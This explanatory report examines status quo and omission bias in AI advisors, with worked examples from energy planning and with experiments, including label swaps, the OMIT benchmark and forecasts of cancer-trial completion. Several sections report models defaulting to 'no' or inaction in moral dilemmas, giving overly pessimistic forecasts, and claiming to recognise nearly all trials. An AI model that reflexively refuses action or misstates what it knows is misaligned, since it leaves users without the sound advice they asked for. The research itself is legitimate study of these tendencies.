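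Costs can explain advice against both building a new reactor and closing an existing one. Reactors are expensive to build but relatively cheap to run, according to *Economics of Nuclear Power* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group. Utility Dive reports Lazard's estimates of $175 to $255 per megawatt-hour for a new reactor, against $51 to $129 for a new combined-cycle gas plant. If those figures are right, building a reactor is a poor deal, but closing one that the utility has already paid for could be too, so the advisor passes the test.

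However, Lazard's low figure for nuclear is about twice the federal estimate given earlier, which includes tax credits. The US Energy Information Administration's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) also warns that direct cost comparisons between technologies are a misleading guide to which is more competitive. And the comparison with a new gas plant does not settle whether to extend an old one, which may be even cheaper.

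Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, meant to account for transition costs. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe, affordable treatment would offset the damage. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. If nobody would want to prevent that rise, the treatment would probably have been a good idea even without the poison.

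The double test works less well for a project that is expensive to build and cheap to keep. Suppose a reactor costs 60 to build, and its electricity is worth 80 during a long power shortage and 40 in normal times, after running costs. A utility should build it if a shortage is coming and keep it running when the shortage ends. Building it without a shortage would lose 20. Refusing to close the reactor therefore shows that it is worth running, but not that it would have been worth building in normal times.

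Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that even the basic test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suggest. Bostrom and Ord themselves limit it to quantities that can vary continuously and say it is less conclusive for very large changes. A choice between one gas plant and one reactor fits the test only loosely, but the test is still useful as a follow-up question to an advisor that rejects change.

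### Reasons to leave things as they are

The first reason to keep an existing arrangement is the cost of switching. If retraining staff and running two systems side by side would cost 20, the new project in the original example needs a 64% chance of success instead of 50%. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, isolates this reason by imagining a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. Many people would then see no reason to prefer the left. Bostrom and Ord caution that people can easily exaggerate switching costs, which arise once, while the benefits of a change may last.

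In the power industry, the cost of replacing plants is currently a strong argument for keeping them. Lazard reports that new capacity has become more expensive and harder to deliver, while rising demand makes existing plants run more, improving their economics relative to new ones.

A second reason for caution is that some decisions cannot be undone. Suppose the new project has an 80% chance of success, and waiting a year would cost 10 but reveal for certain whether it will succeed. Building now is worth 72. Waiting, and then building only if the news is good, is worth 76:

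0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 − 10 = 76

An advisor would then be right to recommend keeping the incumbent for another year, even though the new project is better than keeping the incumbent permanently. This argument depends on learning something useful during the delay. If the year reveals nothing, waiting only loses 10. The incumbent may also be doing permanent damage, such as by releasing carbon dioxide.

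A third reason is that long use can reveal things nobody has written down. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of producing even one case. If a million people have taken the drug, it would have caused about a hundred. So doctors have reason to trust an old drug more than an equally promising new one, provided someone has been recording the reactions. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen replies to Bostrom and Ord with the broader claim that people's inclination toward the status quo probably has some lasting adaptive value.

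Bostrom and Ord's discussion of evolution suggests when to trust this kind of accumulated knowledge. A biological trait is likely to be well adapted to present needs if its role and trade-offs have not changed, if evolution had time to find the best version, and if what helped people reproduce also helps them live well. The same conditions apply fairly well to old technologies and procedures. A utility's routine for restoring power after a storm may reflect decades of lessons, but those lessons are less useful if the grid has changed or if nobody ever tried an alternative.

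Another defense of keeping what already exists does not depend on uncertainty. Nebel draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things even when they could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, for example, God allows Job's children to die and later gives him ten more, but it would be absurd to say that Job is no worse off. Nebel argues that such a reason can justify some preferences for the status quo that would otherwise fail the reversal test, although other reasons can outweigh it.

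Few people value a gas turbine in this way, so Cohen's principle gives little reason to keep the existing option in most energy decisions. It matters more when a new dam would flood a village or a sacred site. An advisor that gives weight to such losses is not necessarily biased, even if a replacement village would have better houses.

### Public opposition as a forecast and as a reason

Public opposition can count against a project because it may make cancellation more likely. It may also reflect harms or rights that deserve weight even if the project would go ahead.

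Opposition helps predict failure only to the extent that it is more common among projects that fail than among those that succeed. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of success before anyone knows whether it faces opposition, and 60% of failed projects and 40% of successful ones faced opposition. Learning that people oppose the project lowers its chance of success to about 73%, which still leaves it clearly better than the incumbent. To bring the chance below 50%, opposition would have to be more than four times as common among failures as among successes. Recorded protest was a poor guide to which of the data center projects described earlier went ahead, which is a reason not to assume such a strong link.

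Forecasting that a project will be cancelled can also help cause the cancellation. If an advisor warns lenders that a project will probably fail, they may refuse to fund it, and the failure will seem to confirm the forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines the same problem in medicine, where a prediction can come true because it led doctors to withhold treatment. It shows mathematically that good accuracy after doctors start using a model does not prove that the model is helping patients.

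The second role concerns what a project is worth. Dams have widespread benefits (hydropower generated 16% of the world's electricity in 2019), but *Global Dam Tracker* notes that the harm they do is concentrated. Suppose the 100 in the original example includes only the benefits to electricity users, and a completed dam would also do 50 worth of harm to people living nearby. Success is then worth 50, and the dam needs a 78% chance of success to beat the incumbent.

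Project sponsors may not report such harms. *Counter-reporting sustainability from the bottom up* collects claims of injustice linked to 38 dams associated with the construction company WeBuild. The categories that describe these claims did not overlap with those found in the company's own disclosures. An advisor that ignored opponents' accounts because they are part of the record of project failure could miss real harms.

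Some objections do not fit into a calculation of benefits and harms. Residents may have a right to refuse a dam that would destroy their homes, even if it would do more good than harm. Bostrom and Ord set such constraints aside and test only judgments about consequences. An advisor can reasonably treat the residents' lack of consent as decisive, but then it should say so instead of giving an artificially low forecast of success.

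The amount of opposition is an imperfect measure of harm. People who live near an old gas plant may have stopped protesting years ago, even if it still harms them. An advisor that cites local opposition should say whether it expects the opponents to stop the project or thinks their objections are justified. Outcomes can test the prediction, but judging the objections requires deciding whose interests and rights should count.

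## Controlled experiments on status quo and inaction

Researchers have tested AI models for status quo bias with label swaps, which change only the option labeled as current. They have also tested for omission bias, using paired questions that change which option requires action. These experiments mostly concern the final step, the model's recommendation.

### One decision in two versions

Suppose a warehouse manager is choosing between two delivery companies, one cheaper and one faster. In one version of the question, the warehouse already uses the cheaper company, and in the other it already uses the faster one. Each company's prices and delivery times are the same in both versions. The model answers on a scale from 1 (definitely the cheaper company) to 7 (definitely the faster one).

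| Answer when the cheaper company is current | Answer when the faster company is current | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Prefers the faster company, and the label has no effect |
| 3 | 5 | Leans toward whichever company is current |
| 5 | 3 | Leans toward whichever company would be a change |

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave 20 models from eight developers 30 bias tests, including a label swap like this one. They wrote a template for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management situations, such as a drug company deciding whether to start a late-stage trial. Each situation had five cases per bias, for a total of 1,000 cases per bias. They reversed the order of the answer options in a random half of the cases because models often favor an option for its position in a list.

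Most of the 30 biases ran in the same direction in the models as in people, but status quo bias did not. On average, the models showed a strong preference for change. Only one other bias had a strongly negative average.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. In its most common form, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. The second row of the table would score 0.4 and the third −0.4. But a move from 1 to 2 scores 0.5, while a move from 6 to 7 scores only 0.14, so a one-step change gets a much higher score at the low end of the scale. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1, are also old by now.

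There are two possible explanations for why a model would prefer change, though both are guesses. First, a manager who is weighing an alternative may seem to have some reason to be unhappy with the current arrangement. Second, the models' training data probably includes many warnings about status quo bias, and the models may overcorrect for it.

The largest average score, 0.54, was for information bias, the desire for more information even when it could not change the decision. Across this test and one other, the models tended to express confidence in a plan but also to want more information before going ahead with it. An advisor like that could favor a new reactor in principle and still help keep the gas plant open, because the plant would run while the utility commissioned another study.

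An advisor's own earlier advice can also become the status quo. Malberg and colleagues described a past decision, either as the model's own or as someone else's, along with evidence that it had been a mistake, and asked how willing the model was to change it. GPT-4o was slightly less willing to change its own decision, with a score of 0.12. Asking the same chatbot to reconsider its advice may therefore produce a less independent review than presenting the plan as a colleague's.

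### Experiments that imitate people

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, contrasts this preference for change with older research. Horton, Filippas and Manning's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, first released in 2023, found a preference for the status quo.

The two results may not conflict, because Horton and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to find out whether a model could stand in for people in economic experiments. People favor the status quo, so a model that accurately simulates a Boston University student who has inherited municipal bonds should show the same bias.

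Advice has a different standard of success from prediction. A model could correctly predict that 59% of people will keep the current option when two options are equally popular, and then recommend the same option to everyone regardless of what they already own. Similarly, a financial adviser can know that clients hold on to bad investments without recommending that they do so. A model that is poor at imitating people might still give biased advice of its own.

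An experimenter can separate imitation from advice by asking the same model what a typical person would choose and what this person should choose, then repeating both questions with the status quo label moved to another option. Only a change in the answer about what this person should choose is evidence of biased advice. New questions are better than famous ones, such as Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question, because a model's training data may include both the famous question and its results.

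### Labels assigned at random

Jhang wrote new questions and tested much newer models. The 32 decisions in the main experiment came from everyday life, including software settings, insurance add-ons and subscriptions. For each one, the model gave the probability that a particular option was better for the person in the story. It answered a neutral version and three pairs of versions that favored one option or the other in different ways:

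- a status quo label, which the question said someone had assigned at random;
- a prefilled default, also set at random;
- advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances.

There was no penalty for switching. A question that describes an option as current may also suggest that it is preselected or that somebody had a good reason to choose it, and many earlier experiments did not separate these three things. Separating them let Jhang check whether the label alone has any effect.

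The effect is the probability a model gives that an option is better when the label, default or advice favors that option, minus the probability it gives when the label, default or advice favors the alternative. If a model gave an option a 52% chance of being better when that option was current and 48% when the alternative was current, the effect would be 4 percentage points. Before collecting the main data, Jhang set 5 points as the smallest effect of interest.

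The results below are for questions that asked for a single probability. The ranges are 95% intervals, without adjustment for the number of comparisons.

| Model and setting | Status quo label | Prefilled default | Informed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | −0.3 (−0.9 to 0.0) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 49.8 (48.3 to 51.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium effort | 0.3 (−1.3 to 1.8) | −1.4 (−3.1 to 0.2) | 53.0 (50.0 to 55.9) |
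| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.2) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 65.7 (59.7 to 71.1) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.6 (0.0 to 1.9) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 71.9 (62.8 to 80.2) |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.1 (−7.6 to 5.5) | 1.5 (−3.2 to 6.6) | 50.3 (42.1 to 57.4) |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 (−9.7 to 6.6) | −0.5 (−8.9 to 6.6) | 64.9 (51.0 to 77.3) |

The advice had effects of 50 to 72 points, so the models' answers clearly depended on the details of the question. The labels and defaults had almost no effect. For GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the zero-width intervals imply that moving the default did not change any of the 32 answers.

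Jhang planned 12 formal tests of status quo and default effects, and none confirmed an effect. Only three of the 12 directly tested the status quo label. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had no such test because a pilot suggested that 32 questions were too few to give a reliable result for it, so its figure in the table is descriptive.

Failing to confirm an effect doesn't show that there is none. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the status quo interval runs from −7.6 to 5.5 points, so a meaningful bias in either direction is still possible. The intervals in the four rows for newer commercial models all stay within 5 points of zero, which makes a large average effect unlikely for questions like these, though Jhang had not planned a formal test for the absence of an effect.

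The bias was also easy to avoid because the questions included statements that the label was random and that switching was free, which is close to telling the model to ignore the label. A real utility's gas plant was not assigned at random, so when planners mention it, the model may infer that somebody had good reasons to build it. The large effects of advice suggest that this inference could matter a lot, and it would sometimes be correct. An experiment that removes it can isolate the effect of the label, but leaves out much of what makes a real incumbent attractive.

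Jhang also asked which option was probably better, not which one the person should choose, so the answer is closer to a forecast than a recommendation. The third advisor in the earlier example, which forecast correctly but chose wrongly, would pass this test. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the label doesn't bias an advisor's beliefs than that it doesn't bias its choices.

Averages can also hide offsetting effects. If a model favored the current option for insurance and the alternative for subscriptions, the two effects could cancel out. This cannot explain why some defaults changed no answers, but it could partly explain the results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, whose answers varied much more.

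### A possible exception

Jhang repeated every question in a second format, which asked for five estimates with a weight for each, and averaged them. In this format, gpt-oss-120b did lean toward the status quo, by 4.0 points (1.0 to 7.0), and toward the default, by 4.6 points (0.4 to 8.7).

Two of the 24 comparisons (six configurations, two formats and two kinds of label) had intervals that excluded zero, both for the same model and format. This is weak evidence of bias, because about one of the 24 intervals should exclude zero by chance alone. Neither comparison was among the planned tests, and the difference between the two formats was also uncertain. For the status quo label, it was 5.1 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 12.4.

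The format more clearly affected how much the models relied on advice. Asking for five estimates reduced the effect of advice from 50 points to 27 for gpt-oss-120b but hardly changed it for GPT-6.1 Sol. A tester who uses only one format may therefore mistake an effect of the format for a stable trait of the model.

The conflict between Jhang's results and those of Malberg and colleagues remains unresolved. The newer experiment used different models, everyday decisions instead of management ones, probabilities instead of preferences, and reportedly random labels. Any of these differences could explain why a strong preference for change became almost no preference. To find out, someone would have to give both sets of questions to the same models.

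### Inaction and the word "no"

The evidence for omission bias is stronger, at least in moral dilemmas and for smaller or older models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) used 13 pairs of short stories and found that models had a stronger omission bias than people did and also tended to answer "no."

Lee and colleagues extended this design with a benchmark called OMIT. In one scenario, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In one version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must say whether the friend should go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer lives on in pain in the first and dies quickly in the second.

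A model whose answers depend only on the outcome should therefore answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Two "no" answers count as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias. Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 scenarios. The last column below counts all the "no" answers, including the one from each pair in which both answers favored the same outcome.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times | Share of answers that were "no" |
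|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% | 42% |

In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward action. Training on human writing therefore doesn't inevitably produce omission bias, and the bias may be smaller still in the much stronger models now in use, which OMIT did not test.

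The average rate of omission bias, 30%, depends heavily on which scenarios Lee and colleagues kept. They rewrote 680 ambiguous moral scenarios in pairs, which left 657 usable ones. A model then answered each one from the standpoint of five moral philosophies, including utilitarianism and care ethics. They kept a scenario only if at least one philosophy consistently favored one outcome and another consistently favored the opposite. The average rate was about 17% in random samples from all 657 scenarios and about 12% among the rejected ones. The bias was therefore most common where the moral question was most contested, which fits Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that status quo bias is weaker when people have strong preferences.

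OMIT also cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no," because inaction is always the "no" answer. The problem is serious for the smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" 72% of the time. If it had ignored the scenarios and said "no" at random that often, it would have given two "no" answers in about 52% of pairs, close to the actual 49%. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, favored the same outcome in both answers in 84% of pairs, compared with about half if it had answered at random with the same share of "no."

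Rewording the question could separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no." If the question is whether to let the friend go ahead, "yes" means doing nothing, so a model with omission bias would answer "yes." A model that favors "no" would choose to intervene.

Suppose a utility's planners ask an advisor whether to build a reactor, and it answers "no." If it also answers "no" when they ask whether to keep the gas plant, the form of the question is causing the answers, rather than caution about new technology. Asking the advisor to choose between two named options avoids this problem.

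OMIT also does not show whether the models prefer inaction or the plan already in motion, because doing nothing lets the friend's plan go ahead. Cases where inaction ends the existing arrangement, like the gas plant permit that lapses without a vote, would separate the two preferences.

Lee and colleagues also tested four changes to the instructions to reduce the bias. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering "yes" or "no" reduced omission bias and made their preferred outcomes more consistent. However, some reductions in omission bias came with more action bias. A model that switches from saying "no" twice to saying "yes" twice has a better omission score but is no more consistent. Testers should therefore report the rates of omission bias, action bias and consistent preferences.

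### A combined score and a risky correction

*CogBias* reuses the questions from Malberg and colleagues, but its Judgment category combines status quo questions with tests of base rates, sunk costs and anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate). Answers in this category shifted by −4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, −7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and −2.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. These combined figures can't show which way the models leaned on status quo questions, because shifts on the other tests could offset or outweigh any shift on those questions.

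The scoring is also a poor fit for a label swap. *CogBias* describes each pair as one question that contains a trigger for the bias and one that doesn't. In a label swap, both questions name a current option, so neither is neutral.

The researchers' attempt to correct the biases matters more for advice about new projects. They wrote pairs of instructions, one encouraging a habit of thought and one discouraging it, and compared the model's internal activity under each. They then used the difference to steer the model away from the habit while it answered. This technique, called activation steering, reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% across all categories.

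For the Judgment category, the instruction meant to reduce bias includes the statement that earlier examples of similar situations "do not reliably predict future performance." But reference class forecasting relies on such examples. If steering made an advisor ignore how other reactors turned out, it could remove justified pessimism along with unjustified pessimism. The advisor might then look less biased on a test but give worse forecasts. Steering against Judgment biases also reduced general ability, with one of the Qwen model's scores on other benchmarks falling by as much as 19 points.

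Instructing the models to avoid Judgment biases did not work either. In *CogBias*'s tests, such instructions lowered accuracy in this category by 4.4%, although they considerably reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list.

### No experiment varies the history of failure

Label swaps and paired questions like those in OMIT do not vary whether the model is given a history of failed projects, so they cannot show whether that history causes a bias.

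Two experiments are more relevant, although neither tests for status quo bias. Malberg and colleagues tested whether a recent example of an outcome raises a model's estimate of how likely that outcome is. GPT-4o scored 0.13, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. A single recent example can therefore raise an estimate slightly, and a famous cancellation might influence a forecast in the same way. But one example in a question is very different from thousands of documents in training data. The score also doesn't show whether the change was a mistake, since a recent example can be real evidence.

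Jhang's base rate experiment gives the model a frequency instead of an example. The model must work out how likely something is after a positive test, when the test catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The correct answer is about 8% if the base rate is 1%, 50% if it is 10%, and about 79% if it is 30%. When asked for a single answer, every configuration was off by only a small fraction of a percentage point on average.

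Weaker models did much worse when similar problems were written as stories instead of lists of numbers. Asked for a single estimate on various scales, GPT-4o mini was wrong by about 16 points on average and Qwen3-8B by about 26, while gpt-oss-120b made almost no error. Capable models can evidently combine a stated base rate with new evidence correctly. But planners who ask about a reactor seldom supply the base rate, so the model has to use one it learned in training. If that completion rate is too low, correct arithmetic will not fix it.

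## Forecasts checked against real outcomes

The third link in the chain is whether a model's forecasts are too pessimistic, which can be tested by comparing its forecasts of real projects with what happened to them. Researchers have made such comparisons for medical trials, prediction-market questions and household decisions, but apparently not for power plants or railways.

### Four models and 675 cancer trials

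*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) is the most relevant study. It uses 675 Phase 3 cancer trials that began after 2015, taken from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Phase 3 trials are large, late trials that usually compare a new treatment with an existing one. Four models estimated the probability that each trial would be completed. The prompts described the disease, treatments, type of sponsor and rules for admitting patients, but left out the trial's title and registry number. Of the 675 trials, 509 (75.4%) were completed and 166 stopped early.

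| Model | Average forecast | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 | 0.148 |

All four models were too pessimistic, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Outdated base rates don't explain this, because 84% of the trials that began by 2015 were completed. A model that relied on those older trials would have been too optimistic.

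The most pessimistic model, Claude, was also the most accurate, because it was best at telling the two kinds of trial apart. Three of the models beat the Brier score of 0.185 that would come from giving every trial a 75.4% chance. DeepSeek did worse because it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Fezzi did not ask whether anyone should start a trial or choose the new treatment, so the study does not show whether the pessimism would change a recommendation.

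### An outcome hidden in the question

The prompts also included patient numbers that partly revealed the outcome. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled. The median was 296 patients in completed trials and 96 in stopped ones. A model can therefore use a surprisingly small number to predict that a trial stopped early.

Fezzi measured this leak with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen completed trial gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The ratio of actual to planned enrollment scored 0.755 on its own, while planned enrollment scored 0.455, no better than guessing. The score of a conventional statistical model trained on older trials fell from 0.716 to 0.556 when Fezzi removed the enrollment figure.

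The language models lost only 0.02 to 0.05, so most of their skill came from other information. But the average forecasts in the table come from prompts that included the leaked figure. Someone planning a new trial has only the planned number, and the models might be more or less pessimistic when given that instead. A test on reactors could have the same problem if the descriptions gave the money spent so far instead of the approved budget.

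### Trials the models remembered

The models had also memorized many of the trials. In a separate test, Fezzi gave them each trial's design and asked for its name, registry number and outcome. Nobody can work out an eight-digit registry number from a trial's design, so a correct number is strong evidence of memory. Claude gave the right number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%. Asking the models whether they recognized a trial was useless for detecting memory, because they answered that they did for 89% to 99% of the trials.

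Of the trials that a model recalled as terminated, between 30% (Claude) and 53% (DeepSeek) had actually been completed. This finding comes closest to the idea that a failure record distorts a model's beliefs, since the models recalled failures that never happened.

However, a memory with no particular lean toward failure would produce nearly the same figures, because completed trials outnumber stopped ones three to one. When Claude recalled a definite outcome, it was right 87% of the time. Suppose it was wrong about 13% of completed trials and 13% of stopped ones. Out of 75 completed trials and 25 stopped ones, it would misremember about 10 completions as terminations and correctly remember about 22 terminations. About 31% of its remembered terminations would then be false, almost exactly what Fezzi found. DeepSeek was right 72% of the time, and the same calculation gives 54%. (Both figures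 assume that trials with a recalled outcome had the same completion rate as the rest.)

So the false memories may be ordinary confusion rather than a bias toward failure, but they could still make a model's forecasts too pessimistic. In the example, Claude would misremember ten completed trials as stopped and only about three stopped trials as completed, so it would remember a completion rate of about 69% instead of 75%.

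### Trials that ended after the training cutoffs

To test the models on outcomes they were less likely to know, Fezzi collected 136 more cancer trials that the registry first listed as completed or terminated on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's training cutoff. The prompts used each trial's last record before that change and left out enrollment. Ranking skill fell sharply:

| Model | AUC on the original 675 trials, without enrollment | AUC on the 136 later trials |
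|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |

The last two scores are not clearly better than guessing. Memory probably explains some of the drop, but the later trials may also have been harder to predict. For instance, some had reached their main completion date years before the registry changed their status.

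There is no sign that Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 came from remembering outcomes, although Claude's published cutoff is June 2026 and it could have seen many of them. Its lead was 0.01 on the 93 trials that became final between the two models' cutoffs, where memory should have helped it most. The lead was 0.24 on the 43 trials that became final from July 2026, whose outcomes neither model could have seen. This larger lead is very uncertain because only nine of those 43 trials stopped early.

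Fezzi reports average forecasts for the original 675 trials but not for the later ones, so it shows pessimism only for trials whose outcomes may have been in the models' training data. People mostly ask AI advisors about projects that have no outcome yet, and the finding may not apply to those.

### Correcting the average with Platt scaling

If a model's forecasts are wrong in a consistent way, a simple formula can correct them. Platt scaling converts each forecast *p* into a corrected forecast *q*:

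log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* · log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

*a* and *b* come from fitting the formula to past forecasts and their outcomes. Raising *a* raises every forecast. If *b* is less than 1, extreme forecasts move toward the middle. For example, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, a 66% forecast becomes 76% and a 20% forecast becomes 29%.

DeepSeek's forecasts of 0% and 100% needed a different kind of correction. The formula cannot handle either value, so Fezzi first changed them to 0.5% and 99.5%. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3 (again, made-up values), the formula then turns them into 33% and 92%.

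Fezzi fitted the formula on half of the trials and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no trial's outcome was used to correct its own forecast. Every model's average forecast rose to between 75.4% and 75.5%. This was to be expected, because fitting the formula makes the average forecast match the completion rate in one half, and the other half had a similar rate. The better Brier scores are stronger evidence that the correction helped, especially for DeepSeek, which went from worse than a constant forecast to clearly better.

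The scaling hardly changed the AUCs because it moves forecasts up or down without changing their order much. A model that ranks a bad project above a good one will usually still do so after scaling.

The method also needs outcomes from many similar projects. Four or five recent American reactors are far too few to estimate *a* and *b*, and a correction learned from cancer trials might make forecasts about reactors worse. An advisor comparing a reactor with a gas plant might need a separate correction for each.

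### Other reasons the forecasts were low

Fezzi's main sample includes only trials with posted results. If sponsors post results less often for trials that stop early, the sample overrepresents completed trials, and the models' forecasts might have been about right for cancer trials in general. But Fezzi first gathered the later trials without requiring posted results, and 192 of those 243 (79%) were completed. This doesn't suggest that the true completion rate is lower than in the main sample, although the later trials come from a different period.

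The wording of the question could also have lowered the forecasts. The question was about the chance of completion "rather than terminated or withdrawn". A withdrawn trial is one that its sponsor cancels before enrolling anyone, so it has no results to post, and the sample contained no withdrawn trials. A model that allowed for withdrawal because of this wording would look slightly too pessimistic.

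A more general explanation is that uncertain forecasters tend to stay near 50%. This looks like pessimism if 75% of trials are completed, and like optimism for events that happen 25% of the time. If records of past failures biased the model toward pessimism, they should lower its forecasts in both cases, so a good test would include projects that usually fail as well as ones that usually succeed.

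### What counts as a failure

A stopped trial is not necessarily a failed treatment. Fezzi sorted the reasons that sponsors gave for stopping 434 trials, including the older ones, by searching for keywords:

| Reason for stopping | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble enrolling patients | 122 | 28.1% |
| Administration, business or funding | 72 | 16.6% |
| Efficacy or futility | 68 | 15.7% |
| Safety or toxicity | 36 | 8.3% |
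| Other or unclear | 93 | 21.4% |
| No reason recorded | 43 | 9.9% |

Only 15.7% of the stopped trials had efficacy (how well the treatment worked) or futility (little chance that continuing would show a benefit) as the stated reason. Some of those could be successes, because researchers sometimes stop a trial early when a treatment is clearly working.

If we count only efficacy and futility stops as failures and drop the trials that stopped for other reasons, the completion rate among the remaining 541 trials rises to 94%. The average forecast for those trials from GPT-5.5, the least pessimistic of the four models, could be at most 89%, even if it had given every dropped trial a 0% chance of completion. The models also look too pessimistic under this definition, probably by a wider margin.

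Whether a forecast was too low or too high can depend on how success is defined. Suppose that 75 of 100 trials are completed but only 45 find that the new treatment is better than the old one. A 70% forecast is then 5 points too low for completion but 25 points too high for benefit. Similarly, two of the four recent American reactors entered service, but neither on budget, so a 30% chance of "success" would have been too low for completion and too high for completion on budget.

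Older studies of medical trials seem to show that AI models are extremely optimistic. *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict which trials would succeed. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 99.8% of the successes but only 0.8% of the failures. GPT-4 correctly predicted about 6% of the failures, and the paper gives two figures for GPT-4o, 15% and 21%. HINT, a program designed to predict trial outcomes, correctly predicted 47% of the failures but missed 42% of the successes. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are based on only about 40 trials each.

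Yes-or-no predictions exaggerate this kind of lean. A forecaster who gave every trial a 70% chance of success would predict success every time and miss every failure. The forecaster would look very optimistic even if 75% of the trials succeeded, which would make the 70% forecasts slightly too low. The results of Jin and colleagues therefore don't necessarily contradict Fezzi's, and the models and outcomes were also different.

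*TrialPanorama* (2025) tested whether five older models could predict if trials would be completed or terminated. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on completed and on terminated trials, was between 51% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also poor at identifying why a trial had stopped, so an advisor with the same weakness could not reliably tell whether the cause was a weak design or a sponsor running out of money.

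### Do forecasting models lean toward "no"?

Forecasting questions usually ask whether something will happen by a certain date, so a model that favors "no" may seem to favor the status quo. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 78 events from a prediction market for Google employees. The market's average probability was 33%, and the model's was 25%.

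They then asked about the opposite of each event, for example that a candidate would *not* become president. A consistent model would have averaged 75%, but PaLM 2 averaged only 60%. It gave low probabilities to whatever the question described, even when that was no change. This bias toward "no" is different from expecting the status quo to continue.

The lean also did little harm to the model's average forecast. The scores that Pratt and colleagues report imply that about a quarter of the events happened, so the model's average of 25% was close to correct and the market's was too high. They suspected that the model was benefiting from a habit rather than forecasting well, so they introduced a weighted Brier score, which gives equal weight to events that happened and events that did not. The market beat the model on that measure.

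But the weighted score can penalize a model for predicting the base rate. If a quarter of events happen, giving every event a 25% chance scores 0.3125, while giving every event a 50% chance scores 0.25, which is better. The weighted score is still useful for checking whether a model can identify the rarer outcome.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) used a similar reversal. They asked 16 models separately for the chances of success and failure in 60 invented scenarios, then subtracted the chance of success implied by the second answer from the chance given in the first. A model that gave a 60% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure would score 10 points toward optimism. Fourteen models leaned toward optimism, by 4 to 17 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward pessimism, by 5 and 8 points.

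These scores measure inconsistency, not accuracy. A model that gave a good project a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of failure would score zero, despite being far too pessimistic. The same limitation affects a small pilot in which Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they recommended acting and not acting. Six had negative scores, which the study describes as caution. But a model that rated acting at 10 and not acting at 90 would score zero under its formula. A negative score means that the two ratings add up to less than 100, so it shows reluctance to endorse either option, not a preference for inaction.

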